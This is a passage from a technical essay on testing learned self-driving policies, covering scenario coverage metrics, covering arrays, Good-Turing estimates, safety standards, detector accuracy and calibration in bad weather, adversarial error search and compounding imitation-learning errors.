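2. They trained SCOUT, the small network, to reproduce those labels from features that the vehicle's perception system had already computed.

On the 2,000 held-out scenes, the large model achieved an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. (F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model reported, and 1 is perfect.) SCOUT missed about one conflict in five. It took about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

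A mostly automated annotator produced the labels on the first 10,000 scenes, though Yildiz and colleagues treat them as human labels. The scores therefore measure how well SCOUT agrees with expert-designed rules, and its agreement with a careful person may differ.

Scene selection matters more for confident errors. A stretch of recording becomes a scene only if data such as deceleration or distance to collision suggest an interesting event. A confident error may produce no such signal, in which case SCOUT never receives that part of the recording. SCOUT also depends on the perception system's features. If those features don't represent an object, SCOUT is unlikely to label a conflict with it.

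### Combinations of conditions

Some errors occur only when several conditions are present at once. For example, a policy might make an error on a left turn only when the sun is low and a white van is in the oncoming lane. Tests could include many left turns, low suns and white vans without ever combining all three.

Suppose a tester describes driving by ten factors, such as weather, road type and oncoming vehicle type, with four values each. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which is too many to test. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a common solution called a covering array, a small set of tests that includes, for any t of the factors, every combination of their values. Testers call this method t-wise testing.

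For t = 2, the ten factors form 45 pairs. Each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test fixes all ten factors and covers 45 of the 720, so at least 16 tests are necessary. In practice, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

The saving is much smaller for combinations of three. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of values for each, or 7,680 triples. One test covers 120 of them, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, or 47%, even if no triple is repeated. If an error needs one particular triple, and every triple is equally likely to cause it, the error has a better than even chance of going undetected even when the tester can report 100% pairwise coverage.

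There is some evidence that small combinations are usually enough. The 2018 paper cites studies in which tests of two to four factors at a time could find more than 90% of software failures. I would be cautious about applying this figure to a learned policy, because hand-written code often branches on a few variables at a time, whereas a neural network combines all its inputs, so its errors may depend on more than four factors. The paper recommends supplementing covering arrays with other methods, such as random testing.

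The method finds real errors. *ComOpT* (2021) applied it in simulation to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found situations in which the vehicle hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists further uses, including three-way tests of lane changes and retesting after a software change. The method compares best with road miles in retesting, because rerunning a few dozen simulations after each update takes very little effort.

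A combination in a covering array counts as covered after one test. One test is enough to expose an error if the policy fails every time the combination occurs. If the policy fails only occasionally, exposing the error can take hundreds of repeats, even though the coverage score reaches 100% once every combination has been tested once.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these percentages are shares of a known list. Testers can also estimate how much is missing from the list using Good-Turing estimation, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

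The Good-Turing estimate uses the classes that have turned up exactly once. If f₁ is the number of such classes in n encounters, then:

P(next encounter is of a new class) ≈ f₁ / n

If a vehicle has had 10,000 encounters and 40 classes of scenario have occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new class is about 40/10,000, or 1 in 250.

The formula works because a class rare enough to have been seen only once could easily have been missed. If a class has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n encounters is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance of missing it in all n encounters and then meeting it in the next one is p × (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly the first expression divided by n. Summed over all classes, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new class is therefore almost exactly the expected number of classes seen once, divided by n.

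The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and that the vehicle will keep driving in the same conditions. It also varies by chance. With an expected count of 40, a tester could easily have found 30 or 50 such classes, which would give 0.3% or 0.5%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this problem is worse in small samples and proposes a correction that pulls unreliable estimates towards 50%. On synthetic data, the corrected estimate of the chance of something new was about as good as the uncorrected one.

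Vipulanandan and colleagues also describe the Good-Toulmin formula, which forecasts how many new classes will appear in further sampling. It performs well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. Ten thousand test encounters therefore support a forecast for about the next ten thousand, but a large fleet may have millions of encounters.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats scenario coverage as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many packets one must buy to complete a set of coupons. If 100 scenario types were equally common, a vehicle would need about 519 encounters on average to meet them all. But scenario types vary widely in frequency, and a type that makes up one encounter in 100,000 takes 100,000 encounters on average to meet.

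All these estimates depend on what counts as a class. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate the share of real use that falls in states with fewer than a minimum number of examples, using data from wearable sensors and hospital records rather than driving. For one set of 1,533 movement recordings, they first defined a state by the activity alone, which gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the estimated share with too few examples rose. With a still finer description, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples.

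In driving, the estimated chance of encountering something new also depends on how classes are defined, so a figure of 0.4% means little without that definition. If the only class is "driving", no class occurs just once in 10,000 encounters, and the estimate is zero. If the description includes the exact position of every vehicle, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%.

An encounter can also expose a new error without belonging to a new class. *STADS* shows that, if testing has exposed no errors so far, the Good-Turing estimate can serve as an upper bound on the chance that an undiscovered error remains. For a driving policy, I think this would hold only if an encounter that exposed an error also counted as a new class. If a white van causes an error during a left turn, for example, the encounter still counts as a left turn, which the vehicle has already made thousands of times.

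### Whether high coverage finds failures

A tester with a limited budget could choose the tests that add most to coverage. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this strategy with others. It focuses on simulators that generate traffic and camera images with neural networks. These simulators may not produce what the tester requests. For example, a tester who asks for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may get cars in daylight.

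Requested, realised and valid coverage are counted separately. Valid coverage includes only runs that are plausible, do not duplicate others and are free of simulator faults. In one experiment with two learned planners, the simulator fully carried out 304 of 360 requested runs and only partly carried out the other 56, so counting requests would have overstated the coverage.

Another experiment used 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a conventional traffic simulator. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving system. Another 299 were valid dangerous events without a confirmed failure, and 690 were faults of the simulation, such as an emergency stop at a broken edge of the map. Each strategy then selected 100 events.

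| Selection strategy | Feature coverage | Valid failures | Simulation faults or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov (coverage, risk, realism and penalties for faults and repeats) | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage found hardly more failures than selecting at random. This makes sense because a coverage score increases with the first event of each kind, whether or not the vehicle did anything wrong.

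The risk-based selection succeeded at sorting known events, which is much easier than finding a failure before running the test. Cui and colleagues scored the risk of events that had already happened in simulation. The WM-Cov strategy also penalises simulation faults directly, so its score of zero faults is unsurprising.

### Where the policy changes its behaviour

Engineers sort driving situations into categories such as left turns, roundabouts and rain because these distinctions matter to people. A learned policy is not given these categories, and its behaviour might change with the angle of a shadow or the relative speeds of three other vehicles. A single category would then contain both situations that the policy handles well and situations that it handles badly, and one successful test would count for all of them.

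If the engineers' categories matched the policy's, a planner should do better in the kinds of scene that were common in its training data. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested a version of this idea. They described scenes from the nuPlan dataset with nine hand-written patterns, such as "ego vehicle crosses intersection", and counted how often each combination of patterns occurred in the training data. They then gave each scene a competence score:

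Competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage here is the number of matching training scenes divided by a target number, with a maximum of 1. Complexity depends on obstacles, the variety of objects, the vehicle's speed, and how close other road users are.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict paths on data from Singapore, tested it on data from Boston, and compared its errors with the competence scores. The correlations were all about −0.1, so higher competence went with smaller errors but explained only about 1% of the variation. But the share of scenes in which even the network's best path ended more than two metres from the recorded one rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones.

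Braat and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes gets unfamiliar scenes right, and that their patterns leave out things that matter. For instance, none of the nine patterns records that Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right. If a network had only crossed junctions while driving on the left, that experience would still count in full in Boston.

The study tested only one short list, and a longer one would probably do better. It also measured error as distance from the recorded path in an open-loop test, so it can't establish whether coverage predicts dangerous driving. But it shows that a reasonable human description can make training data look ample and still barely predict where a network will go wrong.

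An alternative is to measure coverage inside the system. Yildiz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Parameter coverage checks that simulations exercise the variables that affect the system's decisions. It suits a planner with a modest number of meaningful variables better than an end-to-end network, which has a vast number of weights, few of which mean anything on their own. PhysCov combines sensor data with the vehicle's dynamics to determine which part of the surroundings could affect the vehicle. It avoids human categories, but two scenes with the same geometry may still give a camera-based policy quite different images.

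Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's internal units that at least one test has activated strongly. Measuring it requires no list of scenarios, but it counts each unit separately, so a set of tests can activate every unit without producing the combination of activations behind a wrong decision. A strange image that no vehicle will encounter can also raise the score. A test that activates new units is not necessarily more likely to expose a failure.

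Testers can also use the network's internal features to measure how far a new scene lies from the training data. Pal and colleagues point out that such methods flag individual inputs but don't estimate how much of the driving falls in regions with little data. These methods can also miss confident errors. If a network never learned to represent a police officer directing traffic, it may produce nearly the same features for a junction with an officer as for one without. The distance to the training data would then be small even though the tester needs a warning.

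Some methods rely less on a list of scenarios. The Fail2Drive benchmark tests planners on unseen scenarios, and automated search looks for failures directly.

### What standards and rules ask for

The most relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, as is usual in a confident error. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and that developers should minimize the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

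This classification has the same problem as the lists. If a policy has handled fifty left turns correctly, engineers will probably classify all left turns as known and harmless, including the ones with a low sun and a white van.

ISO 21448 requires a testing strategy that considers "the sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). Developers must also demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but does not specify an acceptable number or probability of hazardous scenarios. After release, developers monitor, for example, whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation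 of residual risk* (2025).

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that a numerical acceptance criterion, such as a maximum probability of harm per hour, requires the developer to estimate the probabilities that make up the risk. The percentage of scenarios covered cannot replace those estimates, because it gives common and very rare scenarios the same weight.

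Other ISO standards supply the vocabulary. ISO 34503 covers how to describe an ODD, and ISO 34504 covers the categories and tags for scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking tags from both. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases.

Type approval, the process by which authorities allow a vehicle model onto the market, also relies on scenarios. In 2024, de Gelder and colleagues listed as examples a UN regulation for automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles in four uses. A UN working party had also proposed an assessment framework with several kinds of test. De Gelder and colleagues understand this framework to require test scenarios that adequately cover the ODD, but they left suitable thresholds for their own metrics to future research.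 In 2022, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues called the requirements in existing regulations relatively weak because the regulations required checks of only "a number of scenarios that are critical".

A stricter threshold would be hard to justify while nobody knows how many hazardous scenarios are missing from the lists. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that the events that trigger failures have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a great many kinds of event, each very rare. A developer could then fix every hazard it had found and still be unable to afford enough testing to show that the remaining ones were acceptably rare.

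## Experiments on perception in bad weather and poor light

Almost every list of test conditions includes rain, fog and darkness, but a coverage score records only whether they were tested. Experiments on perception measure how many more mistakes a detector makes in these conditions, and whether its confidence falls as its mistakes increase.

A detector takes a camera image or a lidar scan and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "person", and a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the detector's confidence that the object is real. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold and passes on the rest.

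Precision is the share of boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The most common measure of accuracy, mean average precision (mAP), summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result over the classes. A perfect detector scores 100%.

### Where the bad weather comes from

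Testers can record real bad weather, but datasets of it are small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that one of them, DAWN, has 1,027 images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. Nobody can record the same moment in both sunshine and snow, so recordings made in different weather also differ in their traffic, roads and often cameras.

Testers can also degrade a clear recording by computer, which gives two versions of exactly the same scene. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, a benchmark with 27 kinds of corruption for cameras and lidar, each at five levels of severity. The weakness of this method is that the simulated weather may not be realistic. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that bad weather weakens the laser light,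 scatters some of it back as clutter, and leaves fewer points on real objects, so a simulation that only deletes points leaves out the clutter.

Physical tests avoid this problem. The 2025 paper also uses 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, where staff produce real fog under controlled conditions. On a test track, staff can simulate rain with sprinklers or wait for a low sun, but they can stage only a few scenes.

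### Cameras at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on 3,563 other clear images and on real images of fog (490), rain (1,661), snow (496) and night (487).

Night was the worst condition for every detector, with mAP 50% to 63% lower than in clear daylight. The loss was 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow, and at most 3% in fog.

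The drop in mAP at night overstates the loss for cars and people. mAP gives every class equal weight, although the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather, lost 54% of its mAP over all four classes but only about 27% over cars and people.

YOLO11m also did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, though the fog probably did not cause the improvement. The clear images came from a different dataset, so different cameras and roads may account for some of the measured differences.

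### Lidar and combined sensors

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, avoided this problem by degrading the same recordings. They ran BEVFusion, a detector that can use cameras, lidar or both, on the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. They deleted a random share of the lidar points and blurred parts of each camera image in the shape of real dirt patterns.

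| Lidar points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, lidar only | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| mAP, lidar with clean cameras | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

The lidar detector lost little accuracy when 30% of the points were missing, but almost half of it when 90% were missing. With dirt on the lenses, the mAP of the camera-only version fell from 35.6 to 20.9, while the mAP of the combined version fell only from 68.5 to 65.7.

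These results may overstate the benefit of a second sensor, because Kumar and colleagues degraded only one sensor at a time, while fog and heavy rain affect both. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining cameras, lidar and radar, found that adding a camera to existing lidar-and-radar detectors helped in normal weather, but in real bad weather the gain was small or even negative. A second sensor, like a second layer of software, is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the first.

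### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A drop in accuracy is less dangerous if the confidence scores drop too, because the vehicle can then slow down. Whether the scores drop depends on the kind of mistake.

**A false object** has a box and therefore a score, so testers can measure calibration directly. For detectors, expected calibration error compares the average score of the boxes in each bin with their precision. Mahin and colleagues calculated it for all five detectors, three of which appear here.

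| Detector | mAP, clear | mAP, night | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68% | 32% | 2% | 1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 28% | 20% | 26% |
| DETR | 28% | 10% | 44% | 58% |

Faster R-CNN detected many more false objects at night. Only 18% of its "car" boxes contained a car, compared with 48% in clear weather, and its confidence scores did not fall enough to reflect this drop. DETR's scores were even less reliable, but it was a poor detector even in clear weather, so these results may be weak evidence about its design in general.

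In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of one camera detector and one lidar detector on paired nuScenes recordings, clean and with synthetic corruptions at three levels of severity. Calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the lidar detector.

Engineers can reduce this error by adjusting the scores after training. For example, if "pedestrian" boxes with a score of 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, the system can report 0.6 instead. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such corrections for each class on clean recordings. On other clean recordings, one standard method brought the error down to 3.0% for the camera and 1.9% for the lidar. On corrupted recordings, the error was 7.4% and 7.1%, respectively. The correction was still useful in these conditions, where a vehicle would need it most,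 but it worked much less well than on clean recordings.

The camera's largest remaining errors came from excessive brightness (9.1%), the closest of these corruptions to glare, and from darkness (8.4%). The lidar's largest came from a sensor fault that shifted its measurements in space (11.0%). The direction of the error also varies, so a single adjustment for bad weather would not fix these errors. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, scores can become too high or too low depending on the class, the size of the object and the part of the image.

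**Errors in position or speed** need a different measure, because a detector can correctly detect a car but get its position or speed wrong. Some detectors give a margin of error for each coordinate. If these margins are calibrated, a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. The miscalibration area is the average gap between the stated and actual percentages across all confidence levels.

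After correction on clean recordings, Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a gap for position of 1.7 percentage points with the camera detector and 1.5 with the lidar detector. Corruption increased these gaps fairly mildly, to 3.8 and 5.3. The researchers also tried widening the margins when an object's internal features looked unlike those in the training data. This helped on average, but it increased the gap from 7.6 to 8.9 points with the shifted lidar, perhaps because a car in slightly the wrong place can still produce features similar to those in the training data.

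Speed is a bigger problem because both detectors estimate it for each object without giving a margin of error. A planner that receives a badly wrong speed therefore gets no warning.

**A lost track** is a failure across several frames. The tracker links boxes from successive frames to estimate each object's motion. If an object has no box for several frames, the tracker may drop it and later treat it as new, without its history. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the lidar detector, with 90% of its points deleted, missed an object and detected it only five samples later, when it was closer. At two samples a second, that is 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres.

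The score on the box that eventually appears might be reasonable, but it doesn't reflect the delay. Neither Mahin and colleagues nor Beemelmanns and colleagues tested for lost tracks, because their calibration measures treat each box separately.

### Why missed objects are the hardest case

When a detector misses an object, it outputs no box and so no low confidence score. The planner receives the same input as it would on an empty road.

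This explains how YOLO11m could lose half its accuracy at night while its calibration error stayed close to zero. In clear weather, 75% of its "person" boxes were right, and at night 74% were. But its recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, which means that it missed about 530 of the 829 people in the night images. Expected calibration error is an average over boxes, so none of those 530 people affected it. (Detectors also tend to produce many boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong, which can make the average look good if the tester includes them.)

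Missed objects can also be the most common error in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one dataset missed 58% of the objects in another, while only 13% of the boxes it drew were wrong.

Running a detector several times on the same image helps only with objects that it finds. Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran three detectors 20 times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time. When the boxes for an object varied more between runs, the detector tended to be less accurate. This method can't flag a pedestrian that all 20 runs miss, because there are no boxes to compare.

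If only one run finds the pedestrian, the disagreement is valuable evidence of a possible miss. But Catak and colleagues' method needs at least three nearby boxes before it counts an object, and when Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six models, they removed any box that only one model had produced. Ignoring isolated boxes is a sensible way to suppress false alarms, but it also discards the evidence of a possible miss.

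Sometimes the detector has produced a box for the missed object, with a score just below the threshold. Taylor and colleagues tested whether a lower threshold could recover such objects. For each kind of weather, they chose the highest threshold that satisfied

(n × average share of objects missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 20%

where n is the number of images used to set it. If new images come from the same conditions, the expected share of missed objects is then at most 20%.

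A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Choosing the threshold on night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any vehicle could brake for.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the user state how many false alarms, a, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, discarding it has an expected loss of a × p, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + a). With a = 9, it keeps every box that is at least 10% likely to be real. The rule still applies only to objects for which the detector produced a box.

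For the others, the system needs a second source of information, such as lidar points where the camera detector found nothing, or a pedestrian detected a moment earlier who could not have left so quickly.

### From wrong boxes to wrong plans

Not every detection error matters to the vehicle. A false car in a field may have no effect, while a small error in the position of the car ahead could cause a crash. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, looked for the errors that do matter. They worked with three modern camera detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, and treated each one separately:

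1. They ran the detector on nuScenes recordings that it had not seen in training, and paired its boxes with the true objects.
2. They trained a second network, the error model, to imitate the detector's mistakes. It takes the true objects and a map, and produces boxes that the detector might plausibly have produced. A set of random numbers determines which mistakes it makes.
3. They trained a planner to imitate human driving, using the real detector's boxes, a map, the vehicle's speed and a command such as "turn left". It plans the next three seconds.
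4. They searched for random numbers that made the planner's path collide with something.

Earlier error models usually disturbed each object independently. EMPERROR models the whole scene at once, so it can reproduce mistakes that affect a whole row of parked cars or that put two boxes on one car. It also has 128 spare slots for detections of objects that do not exist. It matched the precision of the three detectors 15% to 32% more closely than the best earlier kind of model did.

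The search starts with the most likely mistakes and adjusts the random numbers in up to 100 small steps. Each step tries to increase

−(smallest distance between the planned path and any other object) + w × (log-probability of the random numbers)

The first term pushes the path towards a collision, and the second, with a small weight w, keeps the mistakes likely. Each random number must also stay within κ standard deviations of its average. If the search fails, it can restart with a different target object, up to five attempts in all.

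The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path hit something.

| Detector | Real detector's boxes | Error model, most likely mistakes | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The planner collided about as often with the most likely mistakes as with the real detector, so the error model seems to be a fair substitute for the detector. Collisions were 65% to 85% more frequent with the widest search than with the most likely mistakes.

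Hanselmann and colleagues found that the mistakes behind these collisions were similar in size to DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. Yet these mistakes could make the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. An engineer who investigated such a failure would find detection errors of ordinary size and might reasonably blame the planner. A review for hard braking would catch some of these failures but could miss those where the vehicle accelerated.

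The search picks the worst combination of mistakes over all the objects in a scene. Each mistake is ordinary by itself, but the combination may be extremely rare, so the 85% does not predict how many more collisions would happen on the road. In the terms used earlier for road testing, the experiment finds triggers that reliably cause an error (a high q) but does not estimate how often a vehicle would encounter them (e).

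The test was also open-loop, so the planner committed to a three-second path after a single set of boxes. In a real vehicle, the next set might correct the mistake, but it might also repeat it, particularly if the fog or darkness persists.

The method currently works only for planners that take bounding boxes as input. Many end-to-end systems instead pass internal features between parts of the network, and Hanselmann and colleagues leave these systems to future work.

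### Testing a whole policy in the same way

Testing at several levels of severity is as useful for a policy as for a detector. If Kumar and colleagues had deleted only 30% of the lidar points, they would have concluded that the detector hardly needed them. A policy may also drive normally up to some level of fog and then fail abruptly, so testers need several levels to find where its behaviour changes.

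Engineers can also use paired runs to test a driving policy, giving it a clean recording and a degraded copy and comparing the two plans. If the plans are the same, the policy may not have needed the missing information, or it may have failed to detect a pedestrian and planned for an empty road. Engineers could tell which from saved bounding boxes, if the system produces any.

Testers can also check whether the system detects its own degradation. They would record how severe the conditions are when object detection gets much worse, and how severe they are when the vehicle slows down, cleans a sensor or stops. If object detection fails first, confident errors are most likely between those two levels of severity. American regulators have asked whether Tesla's system detected its own degradation in crashes in poor visibility.

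Evidence is mixed on whether a system can detect its own degradation. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the detector's internal features drifted away from the training data as they made the images brighter, and a vehicle could use this drift as a warning. But Taylor and colleagues could not reliably separate fog from other conditions when they tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone.

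Scoring is much harder to transfer from perception to driving policies. Once people have labelled the objects in a frame, each predicted box can be marked right or wrong, but whether a plan was good also depends on what other road users do over the next few seconds.

The usual substitute, distance from the path a human drove, is particularly misleading with synthetic weather because the human was driving on a clear day. A policy that sensibly slows down in the added fog would deviate from the human's path and score worse than one that continues at full speed.

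Collisions are a clearer criterion, but a car that drives too fast for the visibility would pass if it happened to hit nothing. Better perception also does not prevent every collision, because a planner can drive into an object that the detector has located correctly.

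## Experiments that separate planning errors from sensing errors

A crash into a car that the detector found can look just like a crash into one it missed, because in both cases the vehicle may drive on as if the road were clear. Telling the two apart requires knowing what information reached the planner and whether a better planner could have avoided the crash with the same information. Tests designed for detectors don't show this, because planning decisions go wrong in different ways than detections do.

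### Why decisions fail differently

A scene can have several acceptable plans. In one scene from Dauner and colleagues, a rule-based planner chooses a different lane from the human driver and stays safely on the road, so it scores high in closed loop but low in open loop. Their learned planner follows the human's lane and scores well in open loop, but in closed loop it begins to extrapolate its own small errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

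Even the human's path is an imperfect standard. It scores 100 in open loop by definition, but when it is driven again in closed-loop simulation, it scores 94 if the other traffic repeats its recorded movements and 80 if the other traffic reacts.

A planning decision also changes what the vehicle observes next, whereas a detector that misses a sign in one frame doesn't change the view in the next. If a planner steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from a position that careful drivers rarely get into, and the training data may contain few examples of it.

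Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on how far such errors can build up, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to, and that each step costs at most 1. Over T steps:

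cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

The bound contains T² because, in the worst case, one mistake makes every later step wrong. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is about ε. A first mistake at step 1 therefore adds about εT to the expected number of wrong steps, one at step 2 adds about ε(T − 1), and so on. The sum is about εT²/2, which is of the same order as the bound.

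With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), a policy would make εT = 0.01 mistakes on average if its mistakes did not affect each other. The bound is 1, a hundred times as many. Some problems come close to the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence prediction problem for which the formula they give yields about 0.5 mistakes with the same ε and T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that the number of extra mistakes cannot exceed T, so the bound stops being informative after 1/ε steps, which is 17 minutes in this example.

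Driving errors are usually easier to recover from, because a car that has drifted 20 centimetres can steer back. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most uTε, if ε is measured in the situations the policy itself gets into. A small drift gives a low u, but a turn into oncoming traffic can make u as large as the whole remaining cost.

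To make ε small in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the engineers add these examples to the data and retrain. This often helps, although the 2020 paper proves that in the worst case it is no better than plain imitation. An open-loop test has the same weakness as plain imitation, since it measures ε only along the human's path.

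### Shortcuts that look like skill

Imitation can also teach a policy to rely on the wrong cue. In the classic example, the camera image includes a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, so the light in the recordings almost always matches whether the driver is braking. A policy that learns to brake when the light is on will brake only if it is already braking.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities. Given that the light is on, the probability of braking is close to 1. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual.

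de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found such errors in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving settings. They point out that giving a policy more information can therefore make it perform worse.

Hiding the indicator is not enough, because the vehicle's recent motion contains much the same information. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking once every 20 seconds, and a policy makes ten decisions a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the driver in 199 out of 200 recorded decisions. If its confidence in each decision is 99.5%, it is perfectly calibrated on the recording. When it drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action and never starts to brake.

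One of Dauner and colleagues' experiments shows a milder version of this. They gave a small network only the car's current motion, with no information about the route or other road users. It scored 69 in open loop, compared with 38 for the rule-based planner. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered both closed-loop scores, from about 50 to 38 and 34.

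According to *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a vehicle's own motion could largely explain the usual open-loop distance scores. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the planner responds to other road users at all.

Collecting more of the same data may not help. Most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that a policy can get worse as recordings accumulate, because the variety in the recordings grows too slowly compared with the amount of ordinary driving.

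### A braking rule that used the same detections

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tested what two learned planners, UniAD and VAD, do when a crash is about four seconds away. Both are end-to-end research models that plan a path from camera images and also report the objects they detect.

The simulator works in a loop. A neural renderer, trained on a recording of a real drive, produces the camera images. The driving model plans a path, a controller converts it into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. The renderer then produces images from the new position.

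Ljungbergh and colleagues built their scenarios from 14 recordings in the nuScenes dataset. They placed another vehicle so that it would stand in the lane, approach head-on or cross from the side, and ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. A run without a crash scores 5. Otherwise:

score = 4 × (1 − impact speed / reference speed), but at least 0

The reference speed is the impact speed if the vehicle does nothing.

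For comparison, they wrote a very simple planner that keeps a constant speed and brakes if the model detects an object less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side of the car's centre. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash. UniAD normally adjusts its network's path in a separate collision-avoidance step, which the first row leaves out.

| Planner | Standing vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
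|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with its collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

With the same perception network, the braking rule avoided nine out of ten standing vehicles, while the learned planner hit almost nine out of ten. Perception was therefore good enough to avoid most of these crashes. The rule tells us nothing of the kind about the other two scenarios, where it always crashed. (Braking can't prevent a head-on crash, for instance, because the other vehicle keeps coming.)

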